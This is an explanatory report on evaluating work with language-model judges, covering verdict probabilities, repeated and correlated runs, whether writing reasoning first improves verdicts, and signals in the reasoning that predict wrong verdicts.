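A pass verdict alone doesn't show whether the judge would pass the work every time or nearly failed it. *TASTE* collected a probability from each model, then converted it to a choice, so a 51 per cent preference counted as much as a 95 per cent one. A graded score keeps this information and lets users set how strong a pass must be before they accept the work.

One such score is the verdict probability. Before a language model writes a token, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Suppose that, where the verdict belongs, "pass" has a probability of 0.54 and "fail" has 0.36, with the rest spread over other tokens. Rescaling the two to add up to 1 gives 0.60 and 0.40. A researcher would use the probability of "pass" to rank works from most to least likely to be sound, and the probability of whichever verdict the judge gave to rank verdicts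 by how likely they are to be right.

The verdict probability takes almost no computation, but it requires access to the model's token probabilities, which not every provider offers. It can also mislead when the judge writes its reasoning first. If the reasoning ends with "so step 4 is false", the model will be nearly certain to write "fail" next, even if another run would have found nothing wrong with step 4. The probability then measures how strongly this reasoning supports the verdict, without accounting for the chance that the judge would have reasoned differently.

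Running the judge several times, with some randomness in its output, captures that variation. The score is the share of runs that pass the work. This method doesn't require access to the judge's probabilities, but it takes much more compute than a single run and the score is coarse. Eight runs can produce only nine different scores, and if the judge passes a piece of work half the time, the share will typically differ from one half by about 18 percentage points.

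When the verdict is a mark, the mean of the judgment distribution is often more informative than the single most likely mark. Suppose a judge marks two essays out of 5:

| | Chance of 2 | Chance of 3 | Chance of 4 | Chance of 5 | Most likely mark | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essay A | 0 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 4 | 4.35 |
| Essay B | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0 | 4 | 3.20 |

The essays tie on their most likely mark, but essay A is well ahead on its mean mark. The probability of each mark can come from token probabilities or repeated runs. For a pass-or-fail verdict, with a pass counted as 1 and a fail as 0, the mean is the probability of a pass.

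Tomihari and Ichikawa (2026), in *LLM-as-an-Improver*, combine stated probabilities with repeated judgments. For each requirement, the judge gives the probability that the work satisfies it (s), that the work violates it (v) and that the evidence doesn't settle the matter (u). Each judgment that cites evidence adds the following amount to the log-odds that the requirement is met:

(1 − u) × (1 − H / ln 3) × ln(s / v)

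H is the entropy of the three probabilities, a measure of how evenly spread they are. When all three are equal, H reaches its maximum, ln 3, so the judgment adds nothing.

Starting from even odds, one judgment with s = 0.8, v = 0.1 and u = 0.1 raises the score to 0.69, and eight identical judgments raise it to 0.998. That increase would be reasonable if the eight runs were independent checks, but if the judge misread the requirement the same way each time, the extra certainty is unjustified. Tomihari and Ichikawa acknowledge that repeated judgments may be dependent and describe the formula as a heuristic with no probabilistic guarantee.

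Their experiments also give some idea of how much a judge's assessments help in choosing between answers. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, models chose among five of their own solutions. Gemma 4 31B solved 83.2 per cent of the problems when it kept its first solution and 87.6 per cent when it used verification to choose one. Qwen3-32B gained only half a point, from 78.1 to 78.6.

### Requiring every run to pass

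Pessimistic verification also uses repeated verdicts, and accepts work only if all n runs pass it. The rationale is that flaws are easy to overlook, so one run that finds a flaw should outweigh several that don't. However, the method may reject sound work because a single run reported a flaw that isn't there.

If n runs are independent and each has a probability p of passing a sound work, the probability that they all pass it is pⁿ. With p = 0.79, two runs would both pass 62 per cent of sound works, four would all pass 39 per cent, and eight would all pass only 15 per cent. If each run has a 30 per cent chance of passing a flawed work, eight runs would almost never all pass it. Requiring all eight runs to pass a work would therefore reject nearly all flawed works, but also 85 per cent of sound ones.

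Runs of the same judge are not independent, though. The same model is reading the same work, and some works are easier for it than others. Suppose the judge always passes 70 per cent of the sound works and passes each of the others 30 per cent of the time. Its average is still 79 per cent. Suppose also that 20 per cent of the flawed works contain an error that the judge never notices, and that it passes each of the other flawed works one time in eight. Its average there is still 30 per cent. A single run looks exactly the same as before, but repeated runs behave very differently:

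| Rule for accepting | Sound works accepted, independent runs | Sound works accepted, correlated runs | Flawed works accepted, independent runs | Flawed works accepted, correlated runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One run passes | 79% | 79% | 30% | 30% |
| At least three of five pass | 93% | 75% | 16% | 21% |
| All eight pass | 15% | 70% | under 0.01% | 20% |

Correlation makes pessimistic verification reject much less sound work, since most of it passes every time, but also catch far fewer errors, since repeated passes don't help when the judge never notices the error. In this example, requiring eight passes lowers false acceptances from 30 to 20 per cent and raises false rejections from 21 to 30 per cent. That may be worthwhile where accepting flawed work is dangerous, but the improvement is modest for eight times the computation.

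Correlation between runs also makes majority voting less effective. If runs were independent, a majority of five would accept 93 per cent of the sound works, and a majority of 15 would accept 99 per cent. With correlated runs, a majority of five does slightly worse on sound work than a single run. Voting favours the verdict the judge gives most often for each work, and the judge fails some sound works more often than not.

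Real judges seem to show a good deal of this correlation. Peng and colleagues found that majority voting improved their judges, but most of the gain came within three to five votes, and the remaining errors were mostly ones the judge made consistently. Claude Haiku 4.5 was more extreme. It almost never changed its verdict when Ayyagari repeated each judgment on one benchmark. Running a judge that stable eight times gives little more information than running it once.

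Two runs per work are enough to estimate roughly how correlated a judge's runs are. If a judge passes 79 per cent of sound works and its runs are independent, both runs should pass about 62 per cent of them. In the correlated example, both would pass 73 per cent. The same calculation is also useful for flawed works, because a judge's false acceptances may be more or less consistent than its false rejections.

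Using different models is a more promising way to get independent verdicts than rerunning one. Peng and colleagues report that the errors of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 overlapped by an average of only 16 per cent on the research reports and 21 per cent on the coding records. That is still more overlap than chance would produce. If two judges each erred independently on 13 per cent of cases, they would both be wrong on only about 7 per cent of the cases that at least one of them got wrong. Requiring all three models to pass a piece of code should catch flaws that one of them reliably misses, but it would also let GPT-5.4 reject sound code for not meeting requirements it had invented.

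## Whether writing reasoning first makes the verdict more accurate

Reasoning written before a verdict can make the verdict more accurate, and a reader can learn something from it that the verdict doesn't show. Either can happen without the other. If a judge of the coat problem works out that the price is 54 euros and therefore fails the pupil's 52, the reasoning has improved the verdict, but someone who only wants to know whether the answer is right learns nothing more by reading it. If the judge works out 54 and passes the 52 anyway, the reasoning hasn't improved the verdict, but a reader can see from it that the verdict is wrong. Researchers measure the effect on accuracy by giving the same judge the same work with and without room to reason, and counting the right verdicts.

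Early results were mixed. According to *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025), the paper that named LLM-as-a-judge gave preliminary evidence that step-by-step reasoning helps, but a later comparison of evaluation methods found that it can hurt. In 2024, *Generative Verifiers* trained models to write out a check of a solution before answering whether it was correct, yes or no. Each solution's score was the probability of "yes", averaged over several such checks.

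### When the judge has to work out the answer

Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, tested three small Qwen 3 models, which can answer directly or "think" first by writing a reasoning trace. The judges chose the better of two responses and saw each pair in both orders. The pairs came from RewardBench, which covers ordinary chat, chat where the difference is subtle (Chat Hard), safety, and reasoning (mathematics and code). The researchers also tried other ways of helping the judges that didn't think. For the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, the accuracies were:

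| Method | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Mean | Relative computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct verdict | 95.1% | 60.1% | 84.2% | 77.1% | 79.1% | 1.0 |
| Three direct verdicts combined | 96.1% | 61.7% | 84.5% | 77.8% | 80.0% | 3.0 |
| Seven worked examples in the prompt | 94.3% | 69.4% | 91.7% | 79.2% | 83.6% | 8.2 |
| Rubric in the prompt | 93.2% | 68.9% | 95.3% | 78.5% | 84.0% | 1.3 |
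| Reference answer from another model | 95.1% | 70.3% | 90.0% | 85.7% | 85.3% | 1.4 |
| Thinking | 96.1% | 78.8% | 87.7% | 96.1% | 89.7% | 1.8 |

Thinking raised the mean by 10.5 points for less than twice the computation. Combining three direct verdicts took more computation than thinking and raised the mean by only one point, as one would expect if the judge keeps making the same mistakes. Most of the gain from thinking came from Chat Hard and Reasoning. On safety, a rubric defining a proper refusal did much better than thinking. Safety verdicts depend on a policy, which the judge has to be given because it can't deduce it.

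Thinking also made this judge's verdicts more stable. When the researchers swapped the order of the responses, it kept its verdict 91 per cent of the time, compared with 83 per cent without thinking. When they padded the worse response with extra words, the figures were 83 and 74 per cent. But even with thinking, the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, stayed below 50 per cent accuracy on Chat Hard and Safety, which is worse than chance.

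Large judges can also benefit from writing reasoning first. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 on JudgeBench, a set of 350 pairs of answers, one correct and one incorrect. Its accuracy was 84.4 per cent without reasoning and 93.1 per cent with it. Qwen3.5-4B, a much smaller model, went from 65.6 to 84.0 per cent. On LLMBar, which tests whether judges can tell which response follows the instructions, Qwen3.5-4B gained 17 points but GPT-5.6 gained less than 2.

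Whether reasoning helps also depends on the type of question. *Reasoning Is Not Free* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen 3 models of up to 8 billion parameters with and without reasoning on three benchmarks. Relative to the extra computation, reasoning helped most in mathematics and coding. On safety and factual knowledge, it helped little and sometimes made the verdicts worse.

### When the judge already has the answer

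*SLMJury* seems to contradict these results, because most of its judges assessed mathematics more accurately without reasoning. Its 16 judges, models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, decided whether answers to questions from eight datasets were correct. They had either 10 tokens, enough for a one-word verdict, or 8,192, enough for long reasoning. Each judge gave 64,824 verdicts per setting. Only 13 judges can be compared across the two settings, because the other three always reason before answering.

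Quick verdicts were more accurate for 8 of the 13 judges on mathematics. Reasoned verdicts were more accurate for 8 of the 13 on general questions, which test things like common sense and working out what a pronoun refers to. These are simple averages over three datasets of each kind, for five of the judges:

| Judge | Mathematics, quick | Mathematics, reasoned | General, quick | General, reasoned |
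|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 75.6% | 86.7% | 62.6% | 70.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95.9% | 94.4% | 58.7% | 80.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 96.6% | 94.1% | 74.8% | 86.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94.1% | 92.0% | 83.4% | 75.5% |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 95.9% | 93.3% | 86.5% | 85.8% |

Differences in what the judges were shown explain most of the contradiction. In *SLMJury*, every judge saw the correct answer, and the prompt for quick verdicts told it to look only at the final answer. Judging mathematics then only requires checking whether two numbers or expressions match, and reasoning can add little to that. In the other studies, the judge normally had to work out for itself which response was right. Some of the difference between quick and reasoned verdicts in *SLMJury* may also come from the quick prompt's instruction to ignore everything except the final answer.

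*SLMJury* attributes the split to the type of task rather than the ability of the judge, but its figures suggest that ability matters too. On mathematics, reasoning helped the five judges whose quick verdicts averaged below 90 per cent accuracy and hurt the other eight, which all averaged above 94. On general questions, the six judges below 75 per cent each gained at least 6 points from reasoning. Only two of the other seven gained, by at most 3 points each.

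The strongest judges may also have had less room to improve than it seems. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, the best judges all scored about 88 per cent with or without reasoning, even though they could see the correct option. Different models stopped at the same score on such an easy task most likely because the program that produced the reference labels got some of them wrong.

### Consistency on easy and hard comparisons

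*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) avoids the problem of bad labels by testing judges without labels. Its test, SAGE, has 650 questions with six answers each. In the easy version, the answers come from six models of very different ability. In the hard version, they all come from Gemini 2.5 Flash and are much closer in quality. A judge compares every pair of answers in both orders, and its instability is the share of pairs on which the two verdicts don't match.

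The standard prompt asks for an explanation and then a verdict. When Feng and colleagues asked for the verdict alone, 10 of the 13 judges became less stable on the easy comparisons. Llama 3.1 8B's instability, for example, rose from 22 to 36 per cent. On the hard comparisons, seven judges became less stable and six became more stable, though three of those six changed by less than a percentage point. The largest rise in instability was Qwen3-30B's, from 41 to 65 per cent, and the largest fall was DeepSeek-V3's, from 47 to 35 per cent.

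The results only partly support Feng and colleagues' conclusion that weak judges need the explanation on hard comparisons and that some of the strongest don't. Without explanations, GPT-4o-mini, one of the least stable judges on the hard set, improved from 50 to 42 per cent. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 hardly changed, although the 30-billion-parameter version did far worse. Gemini 2.5 Pro also hardly changed, but it is built to reason before it answers, so the shorter prompt probably removed only its visible explanation.

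A judge that always prefers the longer answer would be very stable but often wrong, so a stable verdict isn't necessarily accurate. Less stable models did make more errors on questions with known answers, but this comparison between models doesn't show that a prompt which makes one model more stable also makes it more accurate.

### Why reasoning helps or hurts

The simplest explanation for the gains is that the judge solves the problem first and then compares the response with its own solution. If so, a judge that can't reason should do nearly as well when given the solution. Subramanian tested this with 14 "decision models", which return a probability for each option without writing any text. GPT-5.6 wrote one short answer to each question, and the decision models judged only whether a response's final answer agreed with it. Eleven of the 14 then scored between 90 and 93 per cent on JudgeBench,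 about the same as GPT-5.6 when it reasons. Jev, one of the eleven, scored 82.3 per cent without GPT-5.6's answer and 91.4 per cent with it.

Together with the mathematics results in *SLMJury*, this is good evidence that most of the benefit of reasoning first on questions with one right answer comes from working out the answer. Another model still has to produce the reference answer, but only once per question instead of once per response. When the task was to pick a correct response out of 16, one reference answer and 16 calls to Jev cost about a sixteenth as much as GPT-5.6 with reasoning, with about the same accuracy. The quality of the reference also matters. In the tests by Jayarao and colleagues, a reference answer from the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet helped the 4-billion-parameter judge less than half as much as thinking did on the Reasoning category. A reference can also lower accuracy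 when several different responses could be good. Jev's accuracy on RewardBench 2, which includes tests of safety and instruction-following, fell from 81.7 to 75.4 per cent with a reference.

Reasoning might make a judge less accurate by persuading it that a correct answer is wrong or that a wrong one is correct. *SLMJury* has some evidence of both. Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy on one set of school mathematics problems fell from 96 to 86 per cent when it reasoned. Its errors were concentrated on solutions with partly correct steps and a wrong final answer, where it followed the steps and accepted the answer. In another experiment, telling judges to be strict lowered Phi-4-mini's accuracy by about 1 point when it had 10 tokens to respond but by 12 points when it had 8,192, because it began to doubt correct answers.

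Reasoning first doesn't always increase the effect of such pressure. An instruction to be lenient lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score by 10 points when it gave quick verdicts but by only 2 when it reasoned, and neither instruction had much effect on Qwen3-14B. Zhang and colleagues also describe cases in which reasoning brought in irrelevant considerations and led to a worse verdict. But they interpreted selected examples, and a more direct test would be to edit the reasoning and see whether the verdict changed.

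Writing reasoning first can also concentrate a judge's probabilities on one verdict, because they then reflect only the argument it happened to write. Wang and colleagues tested this on four models from 2024 or earlier, which scored responses from 1 to 9 with or without writing a brief explanation first. With scores rescaled to 0 to 1, GPT-4o's score distribution on RewardBench had a standard deviation of 0.10 without the explanation and 0.04 with it.

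If the lost spread does the damage, removing the explanation should help the mean mark more than the most likely mark, because only the mean uses the whole spread. For Llama 3.1 8B, it did:

| How the judge's mark is read | Accuracy with explanation first | Accuracy without | Gain from removing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely mark | 69.6% | 72.2% | 2.6 points |
| Mean mark | 72.7% | 79.3% | 6.6 points |

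The most likely mark also improved, so lost spread can't be the only problem. And when the smaller judges chose the better of two responses instead of marking each one, an explanation usually helped, even though it narrowed their probabilities there too. Leaving it out did the most harm on human preferences from MT-Bench, where Prometheus 2 was 75 per cent accurate with an explanation and 33 per cent without.

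### Judges trained to reason

Most of these judges learned to reason by solving problems rather than by judging. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for outputs that score well, can train the judging directly. *JURIST* (2026) describes this method for small models that judge code. The judge reasons about two programs and picks one, and running the programs on test cases shows whether it chose well, so nobody has to write example reasoning for it to imitate.

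It is hard to say how much of these judges' improvement comes from the reasoning, because the training also teaches them to judge. A fair control would be the same model trained on the same examples to give only verdicts. The available comparisons lack that control, and their results are mixed. Feng and colleagues tested two judges from the JudgeLRM series, which learned to reason by reinforcement learning. On hard comparisons, the 7-billion-parameter version had an instability of 64 per cent, compared with 82 per cent for the model it started from. The 3-billion-parameter version was less stable than its starting model, at 76 per cent compared with 69. M-Prometheus judges built on the same two models, but trained on a large collection of assessments, did better at both sizes, with 53 and 49 per cent.

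*SLMJury* makes a similar comparison for Phi-4. With 8,192 tokens, Phi-4 was right 87.2 per cent of the time and Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus, which had further training in reasoning, was right 88.8 per cent of the time. With only 10 tokens, Phi-4 did better than both, at 89.6 per cent. On conversations, the reasoning model's marks correlated at 0.50 with reference marks from two large language models, compared with 0.21 for Phi-4. On summaries marked by people, Phi-4 was slightly ahead, at 0.52 to 0.49, so the training may have made the judge more like other models rather than more accurate.

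*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) used judges to train other models. Models trained with reasoning judges earned very high marks from a stronger judge, while those trained with ordinary judges did not. This is evidence that reasoning judges are better trainers, but it doesn't establish that their verdicts were right, because the marks came from another judge. Reinforcement learning alone was not enough to produce a good reasoning judge. It first had to be trained on the stronger judge's reasoning.

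A judge that reasons first also needs enough tokens to reach a verdict. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) reports that its trained judge scored 88.3 on JudgeBench, but 83.7 when its output was capped at 4,096 tokens, because some responses ended before the verdict.

### Deciding whether to ask for reasoning

The case for reasoning first is strongest when a question has a definite answer that the judge can work out, but not immediately. If a trustworthy reference answer is available, a quick comparison with it may be just as accurate and use much less compute. If the verdict depends on a policy, writing the policy into the prompt makes more sense. On subtle comparisons of quality, where nothing can be worked out for certain, the effect of reasoning first depends heavily on the judge.

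Going from no reasoning to some usually improves accuracy more than going from some to a lot. *OSReward* (2026), which tests judges of AI agents that operate computers, found that a higher thinking setting raised the weakest judge's score by a few points and the best judge's by almost nothing. Fable 5 is an exception because it did better on the research proposals in *TASTE* with extra effort, but that test is small.

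The average effect of reasoning across many judges is a poor guide to its effect on any one of them. On the same set of pronoun questions in *SLMJury*, reasoning raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 71 to 95 per cent and lowered Llama 3.1 8B's from 92 to 75. The safest course is to run the judge with and without reasoning on the same labelled works and look at those where the verdicts differ. Suppose they differ on 60 of 400 works, and the verdict with reasoning is right on 38 of them and the one without reasoning on 22. Reasoning then gives 16 more correct verdicts, a gain of 4 percentage points. If the two methods were equally accurate, a split at least that uneven would still occur about one time in twenty, so 400 works are barely enough to detect a gain of this size. Counting sound and flawed works separately helps show whether reasoning only makes the judge stricter or more lenient.

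## Predicting wrong verdicts from the wording and structure of the reasoning

Reasoning that doesn't improve a judge's verdicts may still help a reader spot the wrong ones. A simple program can look for warning signs in it, such as hedging words, unusual length or steps that point away from the verdict, without knowing whether the reasons are true. Ahtisham and colleagues tried this with the words of short rationales, and Qi, Dantsev and Sun (2026), in *VERDI*, with the structure of longer analyses. Both methods predicted errors well above chance on most of their data, but neither group checked how much of this came from knowing the verdict alone.

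### Word counts in the reasons for classroom labels

The classroom data came from 63 transcripts of mathematics lessons. Trained educators labelled what the teachers were doing, and their labels were the reference standard. GPT-5, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet labelled the same transcripts from written definitions, without examples, and gave a short reason whenever they identified a teaching move. This produced 30,300 labels with reasons.

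Ahtisham and colleagues represented each reason by its individual words, giving more weight to words that were rare in the other reasons. They trained five types of classifier to predict from these words whether the label was right. The best was a random forest, which takes a vote among decision trees (here 100). It was correct on 81.1 per cent of 6,110 labels not used in training, with a precision of 0.807, a recall of 0.854, and an F1 score, which combines the two, of 0.83. The least accurate, a linear classifier, was correct on 77.4 per cent, so the result doesn't depend much on the type of classifier.

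The published version of the paper by Ahtisham and colleagues says that the random split put all the remarks from one transcript in the same set, a detail missing from the preprint. Reasons about one remark therefore can't have ended up in both sets. The set sizes fit this description, since the training set had 24,190 labels rather than the 24,240 that a plain 80 per cent split would have given it.

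### What an F1 score of 0.83 means here

An F1 score is calculated for one target class, and the paper is inconsistent about which class that is. Its abstract defines recall as the share of wrong labels caught, but its results section defines it as the share of right labels kept.

The published figures imply that about 54 per cent of the test labels were in the target class. If that share is t, the classifier missed target labels amounting to 0.146t of the test set and wrongly added another 0.204t, because about 19 per cent of the labels it put in the class did not belong there. These errors total 0.35t, which must equal the 18.9 per cent of predictions that were wrong, so t is about 0.54. A classifier that put every label in the target class would therefore have an F1 of 0.70 and an accuracy of 54 per cent. Compared with this baseline, the F1 of 0.83 is less impressive than it looks, but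 the rise in accuracy to 81 per cent is still large.

The two readings of the target class give somewhat different results:

| | Target is right labels | Target is wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| Right labels kept | 85% | 76% |
| Wrong labels caught | 76% | 85% |
| Flagged labels that are wrong | 82% | 81% |
| Share of all labels flagged | 43% | 57% |

The classifiers' target is probably labels that are right, not labels that are wrong. Vanacore and Kizilcec (2025), in *How well do Large Language Models Recognize Instructional Moves?*, tested the same four models, among others, on the same transcripts. Only 15 to 17 per cent of the models' "pressing for reasoning" labels were right. Ahtisham and colleagues trained a separate classifier for that label, and its F1 was 0.48. If the target were wrong labels, flagging every label would score about 0.91, and a trained classifier should not do so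 much worse. If the target is right labels, accepting every label would score only about 0.28, so 0.48 is a clear improvement. The main classifier therefore most likely caught 76 per cent of the wrong labels, not 85.

The other separate classifiers should also be compared with accepting every label. About 63 per cent of the "pressing for accuracy" labels were right in Vanacore and Kizilcec's tests, so accepting all of them would score about 0.77, while the classifier scored 0.86. By that comparison, the text helped less with "pressing for accuracy" than with "pressing for reasoning", even though the classifier for "pressing for reasoning" scored only 0.48. The classifier for "restating" scored 0.78, against about 0.69 for accepting every label.

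The fourth published score doesn't fit this pattern. The classifier for "getting students to relate to another's ideas" scored 0.46. A classifier that accepted every label should score about 0.70 if the share of right labels were the same as before, so either that share was much lower this time or the classifier was poor. It still did better than the single classifier trained on all labels, which scored 0.15 on the same move.

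### How much the label alone could predict

Vanacore and Kizilcec's figures for GPT-5 allow a rough estimate of the label-only baseline that the classroom study lacks:

| Label assigned by GPT-5 | Share that were right | Best guess from the label alone | How often that guess is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressing for accuracy | 65% | Right | 65% |
| Restating | 63% | Right | 63% |
| Relating to another's ideas | 56% | Right | 56% |
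| Keeping everyone together | 33% | Wrong | 67% |
| Revoicing | 32% | Wrong | 68% |
| Pressing for reasoning | 17% | Wrong | 83% |

If GPT-5 had used all six labels equally often, these guesses would be correct 67 per cent of the time without using the reasoning at all. Guessing "wrong" every time would be correct 56 per cent of the time. The label could therefore account for much of the main classifier's 81 per cent accuracy, though probably not all of it. The separate classifiers can't rely on the label, and the text seems to have helped at least three of the four with published scores.

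### What the words give away

Some of the words that help predict wrong verdicts show that the judge misapplied a definition. "Restating" means repeating a student word for word, while "revoicing" means repeating the student with changes or additions. Reasons for correct "restating" labels tended to contain "verbatim", "repeats" or "exactly", and reasons for wrong ones tended to contain "clarify", "rephrase" or "confirm". In one wrong case, the judge explained that the teacher had repeated a key part while changing the words. This describes revoicing, so anyone who knew the definitions could tell from the reason alone that the label was wrong.

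Ahtisham and colleagues also counted more general kinds of words:

| Feature | Examples | Difference between reasons for right and wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| Hedging | might, could, possibly | About five times as likely with wrong labels |
| Words about thinking | think, realize, know | About twice as likely with wrong labels |
| Causal words | because, therefore | 0.18 per 100 words with right labels, 0.12 with wrong ones |
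| Contrastive words | but, however, except | No significant difference (1.63 per 100 words with right labels, 1.74 with wrong ones) |
| Length | | Usually shorter with right labels, but longer for "relating to another's ideas" |

They call causal words the primary predictor of correctness, but these words are far too rare to be that. If reasons are 20 words long, about one in 28 contains a causal word when the label is right, and about one in 42 when it is wrong. With thousands of reasons, a difference that small can be statistically significant and still be almost no help in predicting whether a particular label is right.

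The hedging result is stronger, but counting hedges doesn't separate the model's doubt about its label from doubt expressed in the material it is judging. In the paper's example, the model's reason for a wrong label says the teacher clarifies that a measurement "might not be" the whole volume because an object is floating. Ahtisham and colleagues take "might not be" as a sign of the model's uncertainty, but the phrase is about the volume, not the label. The same sentence also contains "because", which is supposed to be a sign that the label is correct. Misread hedges will be common wherever the material being judged discusses possibilities, as most scientific and legal writing does.

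Errors by Claude 4.5 Sonnet were harder to detect. The random forest's F1 was 0.75 on Claude's labels and above 0.85 on those from GPT-5 and o3. Ahtisham and colleagues suggest that as models become more fluent, their reasons for wrong labels come to resemble their reasons for right ones. If that is correct, methods like this one will detect errors less well as judges improve.

Part of the gap may arise because Claude 4.5 Sonnet's labels were right less often than GPT-5's on all six moves in Vanacore and Kizilcec's tests, and F1 falls when the target class is rarer. A classifier that correctly identifies 85 per cent of right labels and 76 per cent of wrong ones has an F1 of 0.83 when 54 per cent of the labels are right, but 0.77 when 40 per cent are. This probably isn't the whole explanation, since o3 was also less accurate than GPT-5 overall and its errors were still easy to detect.

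### Hedging and length as warning signs

Hedging and length are hard to separate because longer texts contain more of every kind of word. Most of the evidence on both comes from models answering questions, not judging. *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models* (2025) proposed using the length of a reasoning trace as a measure of confidence. In *U-Space* (2026), the median wrong trace was 1.33 to 4.79 times as long as the median right one, depending on the benchmark. But the lengths overlapped too much to show whether an individual trace was right or wrong.

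Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested whether hedges help predict errors beyond what length already predicts. On 500 mathematics problems, the number of hedges in Qwen3-8B's output predicted whether its answer was right with an AUROC of 0.807. After Althoubi removed the part of the count that length could explain, the AUROC fell to 0.474, slightly worse than chance. Longer outputs contained more hedges and were more often wrong.

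Other results suggest that hedging sometimes carries information beyond the length of the reasoning. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) compared right and wrong attempts while controlling for trace length, model and item. Hedges were denser in wrong attempts on one task, but their density did not differ significantly on another. The classroom figures are also densities, so length alone can't explain them, but they could still reflect how hard the remarks were to label.

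Models express doubt in different words, so a fixed list of hedging words may miss some of the signal. *SELFDOUBT* (2026) builds a separate list for each model from unlabelled traces. It also counts words that indicate checking, such as confirming an answer, and scores hedging relative to checking. Doubt about a step is less of a concern if the model then verifies it.

Length is probably a weak signal for most judges. In Althoubi's tests, its AUROC ranged from 0.757 to 0.965 when models had to produce an answer to a mathematics problem, but from 0.521 to 0.798 when they chose from a list of options. Picking "pass" or "fail" is closer to the second task. Qi and colleagues tested length alone on a real judge's analyses and got AUROCs of 0.56 and 0.57 on two benchmarks.

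### Whether the steps point towards the verdict

*VERDI* looks at how the reasoning fits together. Qi and colleagues work at the job-search company Indeed, where judges check generated text against source documents such as résumés and job postings. Their prompt tells the judge to list the claims in the text, look for evidence for each one and combine the results into a verdict. This made the verdicts more accurate than asking a single overall question. For example, accuracy rose from 80.5 to 88.1 per cent when the judge checked claims about a job-seeker.

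The method calculates three signals from the judge's analysis:

- Step–verdict alignment = steps whose conclusion supports the verdict / all steps with a conclusion
- Claim-level margin = claims in the majority direction / all claims
- Evidence grounding = length of quoted passages found in the source / length of all quoted passages

A quotation counts as found if at least 80 per cent of it matches the source. A program decides whether a step indicates support or contradiction, either by looking for phrases such as "confirmed" and "no evidence" or by using a small language model trained to recognise the difference.

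The paper includes a short invented example, in which the judge checks three claims about a candidate:

| Claim in the generated text | What the judge finds in the résumé | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Five years' experience with Python | "Python 2019-2024" | Verified |
| Led a team of 12 | No mention of leading a team | Fabricated |
| Certified AWS Solutions Architect | "AWS SAA-C03, 2023" | Verified |

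The verdict is "no", meaning that not all the claims are accurate. Only one of the three steps supports that verdict, so the step–verdict alignment is 1/3. Two of the three claims point the same way, so the claim-level margin is 2/3. Both of the judge's quotations from the résumé appear in it, so the evidence grounding is 1. The paper gives 2/3 for all three signals, which contradicts its own definition of step–verdict alignment.

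This judgment is sound despite its low alignment. Under the instructions, one fabricated claim is enough for a "no", and the judge found one. A judge that follows this rule passes a text only if it has verified every claim, so its alignment is always perfect when it passes a text. When it fails a text, its alignment is only the share of claims it rejected. Step–verdict alignment therefore partly measures whether the verdict was a pass or a fail, which leaves it open to label leakage.

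Qi and colleagues compute a single score from the three signals and four surface features of the analysis: its length and how many hedges, negations and quotations it contains. They fit the weights on verdicts already marked right or wrong, then test them on verdicts not used in the fitting.

### Verdict probability against the reasoning signals

Qi and colleagues compared this combined score with the verdict probability on three public benchmarks. In SummEval, the judge checks whether summaries are consistent with news articles; in FEVER, whether Wikipedia passages support a claim; and in SciFact, whether biomedical abstracts do. With GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, *VERDI*'s score had an AUROC of 0.72 on SummEval, 0.74 on FEVER and 0.91 on SciFact, compared with 0.37, 0.52 and 0.51 for the verdict probability.

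The comparison on SummEval is less one-sided than it looks. An AUROC of 0.37 means that the judge tended to be more certain when it was wrong, and a signal that reliably points the wrong way is still informative. Reversing it gives 0.63. *VERDI* learned from labelled verdicts which way each of its signals pointed, but the verdict probability had no such chance. The table shows what happens when the verdict probability may point in whichever direction works better:

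| Benchmark | Judge | Verdict probability as given | In its better direction | *VERDI* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval | GPT-4.1-mini | 0.371 | 0.629 | 0.717 |
| SummEval | Qwen3.5-4B | 0.373 | 0.627 | 0.681 |
| SummEval | Qwen3.5-9B | 0.417 | 0.583 | 0.654 |
| SummEval | Qwen3.5-27B | 0.325 | 0.675 | 0.637 |
| FEVER | GPT-4.1-mini | 0.523 | 0.523 | 0.737 |
| FEVER | Qwen3.5-4B | 0.494 | 0.506 | 0.699 |
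| FEVER | Qwen3.5-9B | 0.421 | 0.579 | 0.648 |
| FEVER | Qwen3.5-27B | 0.479 | 0.521 | 0.560 |
| SciFact | GPT-4.1-mini | 0.511 | 0.511 | 0.910 |

On SummEval, *VERDI*'s lead for GPT-4.1-mini shrinks from 0.35 to 0.09, and for the largest Qwen model the reversed probability does better than *VERDI*. On FEVER and SciFact, GPT-4.1-mini's verdict probability is close to useless whether or not it is reversed, and *VERDI* remains far ahead.

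Qi and colleagues argue that fitting the verdict probability to labelled data would not help, because at least 99 per cent of GPT-4.1-mini's probabilities on these benchmarks are above 0.999 and so barely vary. But AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so ranking 0.9999 above 0.9991 counts the same as ranking 0.8 above 0.2. If the order carried no information, the AUROC on SummEval would be near 0.5.

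They also report no baseline that uses only the verdict. On FEVER, the number of negations such as "not" and "never" reached an AUROC of 0.718 by itself, close to the 0.737 for all seven features together. An analysis that ends in a fail will usually contain more negations than one that ends in a pass, so the count could just be a proxy for the verdict. Separate AUROCs for passes and fails would show whether it is.

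### Results on a company's own data

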